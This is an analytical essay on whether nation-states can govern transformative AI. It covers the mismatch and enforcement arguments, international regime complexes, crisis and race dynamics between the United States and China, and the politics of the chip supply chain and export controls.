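# Nation-states as the unit for governing transformative AI, and how their rivalry affects the response to a crisis

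## Two arguments about states and transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change economies and societies about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nearly all the law that binds the companies trying to build it comes from nation-states, which are governments with recognised authority over a territory and its people, able to enforce their rules there, by force if necessary. Each state also claims sovereignty, the final say inside its borders without outside command. But AI is built and used across those borders. A company in California can train a model on chips from Taiwan and sell access to it in a hundred countries, and a criminal in one of those countries can use it to attack a hospital in another. Writers in the 1940s wondered whether the atomic bomb had made states obsolete, lawyers asked a similar question about the internet fifty years later,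 and AI has now raised it again. There is also a narrower worry about the United States and China, which lead the field and distrust each other. If an AI system caused a disaster, would their rivalry lead them to act together faster, or keep them from acting together at all?

Governing AI involves at least four tasks. Someone must see what developers are building, which requires inspectors who understand it and have a right to look. Someone must set rules, and someone must enforce them. Whoever does all this must also answer to the people affected, so that anyone harmed by a system has an office to complain to and, ideally, a vote. At present these tasks often fall to different governments. The home state, where a developer is based, has direct legal authority over it and can send inspectors and police. An affected state, which is harmed by a system developed in another country, may have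 better reasons to want rules but no way to impose them.

Whether the state is the right unit for governing transformative AI depends on whether it is able, willing and legitimate. It is able if it has the necessary knowledge, legal power and force. Its willingness depends on what its government and industries want. It is legitimate if the people who live with its decisions, at home and abroad, have good reason to accept them. An actor can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The United States is better able than anyone to govern the companies in San Francisco, but its governments have often preferred to leave them alone. The United Nations has a better claim to speak for everyone, but it can hardly inspect a laboratory without some government's permission. A company can switch off its own model within the hour, which no parliament can do, but the public did not elect it.

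### The mismatch argument

The best-known case against the state as the unit for AI comes from Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group; Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was running another, Inflection AI, when the essay came out. Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems and the harm they do cross borders, so one country's rules protect it poorly if other countries have none.
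2. The technology changes faster than governments can write law.
3. Private companies hold the knowledge and own the systems, so even a quick and well-meaning government does not know what it is regulating.
4. Hence states, acting through their ordinary laws and treaties, cannot govern AI.

The claim about borders rests on how easily software can be copied. Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked onto the internet in March 2023, within days of its release. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium and a factory, but someone who steals a model needs only a computer, and Bremmer and Suleyman estimate that renting one that can run a mid-sized model costs a few dollars an hour. They also contrast AI safety with climate change. Progress on climate change is the sum of what every country does, so a country that does too little slows progress but doesn't undo the others' work. They think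 AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because one dangerous system that gets loose could do the damage by itself.

*The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes states putting up digital borders and notes that AI systems, too, now need export licences. These licences give governments real control over lawful sales, but they cannot bring back a file that somebody has already copied.

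On speed, Bremmer and Suleyman point out that the European Union needed a decade or more to produce its rules for internet platforms, while the computation used to train the largest AI models grew about tenfold every year. A deeper difficulty may be that governments lack firsthand knowledge of AI. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, compares AI with the early internet, which the American Defense Department funded and whose basic protocols public agencies and universities designed. Officials knew that technology because it was developed in their own institutions. By contrast, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to the Stanford AI Index, which Kim cites. Hiring the companies' engineers would not be enough to close this gap, since the companies themselves learn what a model can do only after they have trained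 it.

Kim still sees a role for states, and offers genetically modified crops as a counter-example. In the 1990s governments did not try to match the biotechnology companies' research. They shaped the industry without owning it, by deciding which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to prove safety beforehand. The analogy is encouraging only up to a point, because AI models don't need fields or have to pass through ports as crops do.

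*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, gives figures for the claim about companies. Industry estimates at the time put the 2026 capital spending of the largest data-centre companies at $527 billion worldwide (later counts run higher), and the digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. By comparison, the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years.

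The contrast is less serious than it looks, because inspecting something costs less than building it, and nobody expects a bank examiner to have as much money as the bank. The other problems Chatham House describes matter more. Regulators lack the computing power to test leading models independently, cannot recruit enough people who could do it, and cannot compel companies to hand over training data or the full results of safety tests, so they rely on what developers choose to report. Yet a parliament could fix some of these problems by changing the law. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general models because they feared for their own industries. In terms of the three questions, that is a failure of will, though in the mismatch argument it tends to count as a failure of ability.

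Bremmer and Suleyman's remedy is also milder than their premises suggest. They want AI companies to attend international summits and sign agreements because, they argue, rules that leave out the people who control the technology will fail. But states would keep the final veto, and their proposed world body for AI emergencies would draw its authority from governments and work with national regulators. They admit that companies do not get their power from voters or a social contract. Suleyman would himself have gained a seat under this proposal, though the essay does disclose his company. The argument supports the conclusion that states cannot govern AI by themselves, but its proponents offer no unit that could govern it without states.

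### The enforcement argument

In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A church or a football league can expel a member who breaks its rules, but only the state, or someone acting with its permission, may lock the member up or seize his house. The argument for governing AI through states starts from this monopoly, because a rule that matters will sooner or later meet someone who refuses to obey, and then somebody has to be able to use force. A state's force stops at its border, but a network that crosses the border has offices, staff, bank accounts, cables and machines on both sides. A state that controls the parts on its own soil can govern much of what the network does there.

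Two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, made this argument about the internet in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They were answering people like John Perry Barlow, who told the governments of the industrial world in 1996 that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Their main example was a French lawsuit against Yahoo, whose American auction site offered Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids selling. According to Gannon's *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, Yahoo replied that it could not know where its visitors were and would therefore have to obey every country's laws at once. During the case, software appeared that could locate users, the plaintiffs showed this to the court, and Yahoo lost in 2000. France could enforce the ruling because Yahoo had assets there.

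Yahoo then removed the auctions everywhere, including in the United States, where they were legal. Movius (2007), in *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, counts this against the book, because Goldsmith and Wu said the internet was coming to follow national borders, and the French rule had taken effect outside France. For AI, the rule's effect abroad may be the more interesting result, because a state with a market that a company wants to keep can sometimes change what the company does in other countries too.

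Goldsmith concedes in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a newspaper article about the ruling, that France can do nothing directly to an operator with nothing in the country. It has to act on users, internet providers and financial firms inside France. This can be enough. The owners of Sealand, a sea platform that offered to host websites beyond the reach of any law, found they still needed credit-card companies to take customers' money and telephone and satellite companies to carry data, and states could reach all of those companies. EBay, which presented itself as a self-governing community of traders, depended on American courts and police to deal with fraud.

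Most later developments fit Goldsmith and Wu's book. In *Litigating Data Sovereignty*, Woods warns that states that cannot get their way over data in the cloud will typically take physical control of local network equipment. In a separate essay, written more than ten years after the book, Woods judged that Goldsmith and Wu had been right, because governments demand local storage, courts order material taken down, and companies adjust their products country by country. Chander finds that governments are going further and requiring local companies to store the data, so that no foreign court can order it handed over.

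AI companies also have offices that states can search. On 3 February 2026 the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor searched the French offices of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, in an inquiry into sexual images of children and deepfakes, among other things. The inquiry also covered Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s French X Office Searched in Prosecutor’s Grok, Bias Probe* (2026), the prosecutor summoned Musk and X's former chief executive to voluntary hearings in April and planned to summon other employees. The inquiry had by then been running for about a year, which supports the complaint that states are slow, but the prosecutor was still able to search the offices.

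International bodies usually rely on national governments for enforcement. The Washington Examiner's *X offices raided in Paris as part of Grok investigation* reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported the search, while the French unit carried it out. Governments gave international bodies staff, budgets and sometimes the power to make binding law, but kept control of the police and prisons. If a company or country flatly refuses a decision from Brussels or the UN, a national government must therefore choose whether to enforce it.

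The enforcement argument shows that states can govern companies present on their soil, which is narrower than governing AI, and states hold this power very unequally. France could search X's office because it was in Paris. A poorer country with a small market and no office or data centre has almost nothing to seize, and Chatham House observes that many such countries put access to American or Chinese technology ahead of writing their own rules. The argument therefore applies mainly to a few states, above all the home states of the big developers.

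Goldsmith and Wu accepted imperfect control. A speed limit does not stop every speeding driver, and China's internet filters do not stop every clever dissident, but both change what most people do. That is a fair standard for hate speech or fraud, but a poor one for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, where one copy in the wrong hands may be too many. Goldsmith himself told Greg Ross of *American Scientist Online* in an e-mail interview that computer viruses and attacks that flood a website with traffic were hard for any institution to stop worldwide. Here the two arguments do conflict, because the enforcement side has shown that most people will comply, while the mismatch side is worried about the exceptions. Which matters more depends on how much harm a single failure could do, a question about the technology on which political theory has little to offer.

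Force also works regardless of who uses it. Yahoo agreed in 2002 to block material that the Chinese government considered sensitive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* recounts that the company later gave the authorities the identity of a dissident journalist, who went to prison. As enforcement, this succeeded. Partly for this reason, Movius thought the book too fond of the state, and Mueller (2006) accuses it of "premature triumphalism" in the full title of a review, *The New Cyber-Conservatism*.

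### Other units, and a patchwork of them

If the state falls short, five other candidates present themselves.

- Companies know their systems best and can alter them overnight, but they answer to their owners.
- Regional unions, above all the European Union, can write binding law for a large market and rely on their members to carry out much of it.
- World bodies such as the United Nations take in nearly every government and can compel very few.
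- Small coalitions, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, agree more easily because they leave the difficult countries outside.
- Overlapping institutions divide the work among many bodies, with none in overall charge.

The last of these is called a regime complex. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to end up with one, much as climate policy did. The climate complex includes a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks and a network of cities, none of which commands the others. Klein and Patrick see advantages in this arrangement, since different bodies can work on science, standards, shared benefits and security at the same time, membership can vary with the subject, and work can begin on voluntary terms without waiting years for a treaty. Some of the pieces for AI already exist,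 and Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists a chain of national safety institutes, expert reports for the UN and the British government, and a Council of Europe convention.

Klein and Patrick acknowledge the drawbacks of a regime complex. With nobody in charge, some tasks are neglected and others are duplicated. A government that dislikes one forum can switch to another or found a rival, which the United States and China are especially likely to do. They treat the governance of cyberspace, which split in this way, as a warning. It is also hard to see where a regime complex would get the enforcement power that single world bodies lack, except, again, from its member states.

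The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that incompatible national rules are the new reality and "not a failure". It expects that the banks, hospitals and city governments that use AI will increasingly make the decisions about it, and argues that one scheme for all of them was never likely. Goldsmith made a related argument about the internet in his interview with Ross. He said that several billion people would dislike any single rule on speech or privacy for six billion, whereas separate national rules let people live with their differences.

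I accept this for a hospital's diagnostic software, whose mistakes mostly stay in the hospital, but it applies poorly to systems whose failures spread. The Council's article covers only the adoption of AI, not chips or data centres, so it contradicts Bremmer and Suleyman less directly than its title might suggest. Movius instead questions legitimacy, because "people here prefer it that way" is a weak defence of national differences that include the suppression of dissent.

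In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the philosopher Mathias Risse argues that the trouble lies within states themselves. For its rules to serve human rights, a regulator must meet three conditions at once. It needs governance reach, the practical capacity to make and enforce rules for the main developers. It needs technological power, with advanced AI development inside its own jurisdiction. And it needs a commitment to rights that holds even against the interests of the state and the market. He thinks no major jurisdiction meets more than two. China has reach and technology, and uses both to watch its citizens. The United States has the most technology, but its federal rules are weak and scattered. The European Union has the firmest commitment to rights but builds few of the leading models, so it regulates systems that others design.

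Risse adds that the three are logically compatible, and each government could in principle acquire what it lacks. His conditions are stricter than some purposes require. A government indifferent to free speech could still competently protect dangerous models from theft. But the objection holds when the question is whether the people affected should accept a state's authority over AI, and it is strongest for foreigners, who have no vote in any of the three places.

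### Crises and rivalry

Much of the hope for better AI governance depends on a crisis. Chatham House argued in March 2026 that a lasting system may emerge only in response to one, once doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than cooperating. Whether that is plausible depends partly on the kind of crisis.

A sudden crisis becomes undeniable within days or weeks and forces quick decisions, as when a large bank is about to fail. A slow crisis builds over years, with no single moment that compels anyone to act. Seabrooke and Tsingou (2018), in *Europe's fast- and slow-burning crises*, call these fast-burning and slow-burning, and give Europe's low birth rate as an example of the slow kind. They write that politicians say less about the danger in a slow crisis because they do not want to be held responsible for the cost of remedies that may take several elections to work. Speed alone does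 not determine the response, since youth unemployment in Europe did immediate damage and drew plenty of attention, but a common European response was still hard to organise.

The kinds of crisis also overlap. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes the "creeping crisis", a threat that develops slowly, has no clear start or finish, and may go unnoticed or be widely known without anyone doing enough about it. It cites COVID-19 as a reminder of such crises. The pandemic reached most governments within a few weeks in early 2020, but it exposed weaknesses that were years old. AI could well follow this pattern, with a long period of small incidents before a large one.

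Countries may fail to agree on a response even to a danger they all recognize. One reason is the collective action problem, in which all countries would gain if each did its share, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. A country that requires its AI companies to run expensive safety tests bears the cost itself, perhaps by losing investment to other countries, while every other country benefits from the added safety. Chatham House describes the European Union drifting from safety towards competitiveness under roughly this kind of pressure, as well as fear of American retaliation.

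Governments may also care about relative gains, judging a deal by who gains more from it as well as by whether they gain. If a treaty would raise one country's income by 2 per cent and its rival's by 5, the first may refuse it even though both would be richer, because the gap between them is what would count in a later conflict.

In a race dynamic, each side moves faster and takes more risk because it fears the other will get ahead. Bremmer and Suleyman thought in 2023 that Washington and Beijing were already in one. In their view, each worried more about the other gaining an edge in AI than about any danger from the technology itself, and both saw pausing to assess that danger as unilateral disarmament.

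A government racing out of fear can look the same from outside as one racing out of ambition, but the two respond to different remedies. A government that races only because it is afraid might stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped, so verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, could change its decision. Verification matters less to a government that wants to be ahead. It can also expose a country's secrets. Chatham House judged in March 2026 that China could not accept any scheme that gave outsiders access to its confidential training processes or to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

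## The chip supply chain and national industrial policy

If states can govern any part of AI through their control of territory, it should be the chips used to train models. Unlike a trained model, which a thief can copy within hours, chips are physical goods that a few companies make in a few places and that have to pass through customs. But the steps in making a chip are spread over several countries, so a government that controls one step depends on others for the rest.

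### One chip from design to data centre

The H200 is a processor for training and running AI models, made by the American company Nvidia. It is no longer Nvidia's best, but it is the one the US government lets China buy.

The supply chain starts in California, where Nvidia's engineers describe what a chip should do and specialised software turns the description into a layout of about 80 billion transistors. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) names Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA as the dominant suppliers of this software. The first two are American, and the third is a German group's subsidiary that grew out of an American firm. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a sponsored graphic whose figures are best taken as rough, Nvidia's chips made up 65.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the main chip sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.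 Google's made up about 22 per cent, and those of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, about 3 per cent.

Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips for other companies. TSMC prints the finest layers of the pattern onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off ultraviolet light that mirrors focus into lines thousands of times thinner than a hair. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. It buys the mirrors and lasers from two German firms and makes the light source in San Diego. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon.

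TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), using the same data, puts Samsung of South Korea second with 5.9 per cent and China's Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) third with 5.4 per cent. These shares count every kind of chip, including cheap ones for fridges and cars, so they understate TSMC's lead in the most advanced chips.

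An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly and consists of ordinary memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts the second-quarter revenue shares, which are rounded, at 50 per cent for South Korea's SK hynix, 33 for Samsung, also South Korean, and 18 for the American company Micron. TSMC then joins processor and memory on a single base, a step called advanced packaging, and does most of this in Taiwan too. For much of the AI boom, packaging limited Nvidia's output as much as the printing of the chips did.

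The finished H200 goes into a server, usually assembled by a Taiwanese manufacturer, and then into a data centre. An American company most likely owns it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Anyone without such chips can rent time on them. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26 per cent of the cloud services market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4 per cent, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

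The United States leads in design, design software and cloud computing, but it cannot make an H200 without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan can print and package the chip, but it uses machines it cannot build and designs it does not own. The Netherlands makes one indispensable type of machine. China comes closest to having the whole chain at home, with its own design software, processors, foundries, memory makers and clouds, but it trails the leaders at nearly every one of these steps.

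### The power to watch and to cut off

"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman in *International Security*, argues that global networks tend to grow lopsided. It disputes a common argument among economists that trade makes countries depend on each other more or less equally, and so gives each a reason to behave. In Farrell and Newman's account, new users join the network that already has the most users, so banks, websites and factories come to rely on a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub gains two kinds of power.

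"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two ways a state can use its authority over a network hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell, is the ability to watch the traffic passing through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to shut others out. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A government also needs agencies and laws capable of using its authority over a hub. The European Union has a large market, but its central institutions are weak and it often lacked such agencies and laws.

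SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but American power over it came from a data centre in Virginia and the threat of sanctions. American power over chips is similar. TSMC and ASML are foreign companies, but their equipment contains American parts and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, and a company that defies it risks losing its American suppliers. Taiwan and the Netherlands also rely on the United States for their defence. The state that can use a chip hub is therefore the one whose law and protection reach it, even if the hub is in another country.

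Farrell and Newman also expected the target to respond by finding routes around the hub, building its own hub or looking for one it can use against the other side, and China has tried all three.

### Controls and counter-controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the American Commerce Department that issues export licences, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the follow-up on equipment, describes the first rule's purpose as limiting China's ability both to buy such chips and to make them. The bureau considered the chips critical for military advantage.

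The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by selling versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower connections but were otherwise nearly as good. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test and instead restricted chips based on their total processing power and their processing power relative to size. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit under the new limits.

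The United States needed allies to make its equipment controls work, because American firms were not the only suppliers. After American lobbying, the Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older types of equipment. In December 2024 Washington added controls on high-bandwidth memory and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry. These aims go well beyond keeping chips out of weapons, and no Chinese government could be expected to accept them.

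China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors, missiles and some chipmaking equipment. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, though the metals are not especially rare. In 2023 it began to license exports of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in chips, and it banned their sale to the United States the day after the December 2024 rules came out. In April 2025, as Washington raised tariffs, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week.

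On 9 October 2025 China went further, announcing rules under which a foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Beijing would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case. The rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, now directed at the United States. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. China left the April licence requirements in place.

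The American position on chips had begun to shift before that meeting. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then asked Nvidia for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Chinese officials questioned whether the chip was secure and told companies to avoid it. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government.

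Few Chinese companies have bought the H200. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He attributed this to China building up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Chinese companies may also have had little need to buy the H200 while they could rent better chips abroad.

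### Chips that China could rent

Until November 2026, US law was at best unclear on whether Chinese companies could use restricted AI chips remotely. A Chinese company could not import Nvidia's best processors, but a data centre in Malaysia could, and the Chinese company could send its work there over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to be regularly named among the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that providing computing power was a service and fell outside its rules, because no goods changed hands.

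The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule came out in mid-November and took effect on the 19th. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Under its main provision, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

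The unit is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the threshold of 12,000,000 units equals 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. That is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips at the leading laboratories' largest sites. A Chinese company could still run ordinary software abroad but could not train a leading model, at least at any one site or group of linked sites.

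The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Thailand takes on a large Chinese customer next year, it will need American permission to use machines it has owned since 2024. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to supply this information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Earlier controls mostly cut buyers off, but this one is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon because it makes private companies collect information about computing worldwide and keep it where American officials can ask for it.

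Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case monthly reports are enough. The five governments had no vote on this. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That requirement is a small example of a chokepoint leading another state to make its own rules.

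The rule has a legal weakness and a political one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power, though it now holds that the ban has existed since 2023. The government was also divided over whether to issue the rule, and the official announcement specified that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it.

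The other weakness is that enforcement depends on sellers and landlords who profit from the business. Smuggling had already exposed this problem. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows how little is known about where these closely controlled chips end up. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by mislabeling them.

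In 2024 TSMC found that processors it had made for another Chinese customer matched parts inside Huawei's AI chips, which TSMC was not allowed to make. Foundries have since had to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA also reports, citing TechCrunch, that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned days before the rule came out, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of Nvidia's customers. True or not, the allegation raised the question of how far Washington could rely on companies to police their own sales.

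### What governments have bought

Governments have also tried to establish missing steps of the chain in their own countries. The table lists the largest public programmes, with approximate dollar values at 2025 exchange rates.

| Place | Main public money | Goal | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $52.7 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022, $39 billion of it for factories, plus a tax credit | Make the most advanced chips at home again | TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024; the government owns about a tenth of Intel |
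| China | Three state funds since 2014, about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion), plus local subsidies | Meet 70 per cent of its own chip needs by 2025 | Missed by a wide margin; strong growth in older chips and memory |
| European Union | €43 billion ($50 billion) in public and private money under its Chips Act of 2023 | 20 per cent of world output by 2030 | The EU's auditors forecast 11.7 per cent; Intel dropped a large German factory |
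| Japan | About ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Make leading chips by 2027 through a new company, Rapidus | TSMC makes older types at Kumamoto; Rapidus showed prototypes in 2025 |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won ($23 billion), largely loans | Keep its lead in memory and catch up in other chips | About five-sixths of high-bandwidth memory; Samsung's foundry has lost ground |
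| Gulf states | Sovereign wealth funds, with no comparable total | Become a centre for AI computing | Large campuses under construction, on chips that need American licences |

The sums are not strictly comparable, because the European figure includes private money that officials hoped to attract and the Korean one consists largely of loans. They also look smaller next to company spending. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Congress set aside slightly less than that for factory grants for the entire United States.

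Subsidies have worked best where they brought in a company that already had the expertise. TSMC's factories in Arizona and Kumamoto are both running, while Intel's in Germany never opened. The United States has gained some insurance this way, but it depends on a Taiwanese company that still develops its newest processes in Taiwan. South Korea's record shows that a country can lose ground in one product while extending its lead in another. Samsung's share of the foundry market fell from 12.4 per cent at the start of 2023 to 5.9 per cent in mid-2026, according to *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026), a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

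The Gulf states took a different course, entering the supply chain at its last stage, data centres, by offering cheap energy, land and capital. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. That November the US government licensed the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on the condition that both met American security requirements. A Gulf government can therefore own a data centre and its electricity supply but still need US approval for the chips.

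### Sovereign AI and Pax Silica

Many governments now describe this spending as a search for sovereign AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define the term as the extent to which a nation controls its AI technologies independently. They propose two measures, each running from 0 to 1. One is the share of the computing power a nation uses that it controls itself, and the other is the equivalent share for leading models. A country that runs everything on its own modest machines would score 1 on computing and still be weak, so they count national power separately. In their comparison with air power, a country that buys foreign fighter jets has an air force but depends on the seller for spare parts.

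Clancy and Naugle's model, a causal diagram that they have not yet tested against data, includes a simple mechanism for a race. Chips, electricity, water and skilled workers all take time to build up, and growth stalls when any of them runs short. A government that sees a rival growing can add to its own supplies or damage the rival's, and the rival faces the same choice. Governments can do this damage through export controls or by attacking data centres, as Clancy and Naugle note Iran has done with drones. Data centres are vulnerable because they can't be moved, which is a particular concern for the Gulf states.

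Most countries cannot fully control their own chip supply chain, and Pax Silica is the American offer to them. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the supply of everything from minerals to AI models. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain signed at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed within about two months. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies matter most to the coalition, took part in the first meeting but did not sign. The declaration, which is not a treaty, commits its members to work together on investment and on protecting sensitive technology, and leaves each of them to pass its own laws.

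Chatham House calls the result a "coalition of capabilities", in which members trade economic benefits instead of professing common values. Qatar and Australia could therefore agree on mineral supplies even if they would not agree on free elections. But interests change, and a member that joined for access to Nvidia's chips has less reason to stay once it can buy good ones elsewhere, or once Washington starts to license its purchases. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and eleven months later it was on the list of five countries that need licences.

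Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects more countries to see reliance on others as a danger and to look for alternatives, even ones that perform less well. She argues that the AI industry may become more fragmented and harder for the United States and China to dominate. If so, the controls aimed at China will also have reduced US influence over friendly countries.

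### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

On one reading, a handful of states can enforce rules on everyone, because no one can build transformative AI without chips whose supply they control. On another, each time they use that control they push the targeted country to develop its own supply, so that in ten or fifteen years there will be two separate supply chains and these states will no longer be able to enforce rules by withholding chips.

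Market shares mostly support the first reading. China's three main foundries together had 8.5 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), another United Daily News report, based on a Taiwanese envoy's reading of TrendForce's data. Taiwan has an interest in this conclusion, so the raw figures are worth checking. SMIC's quarterly revenue rose from $1.46 billion at the start of 2023 to about $3 billion in mid-2026, but its share stayed between 5.1 and 6 per cent because AI was making the whole market grow just as fast. Most of the new spending went to the advanced chips that SMIC finds hardest to make without ASML's best machines, so the equipment controls seem to have done what their designers wanted.

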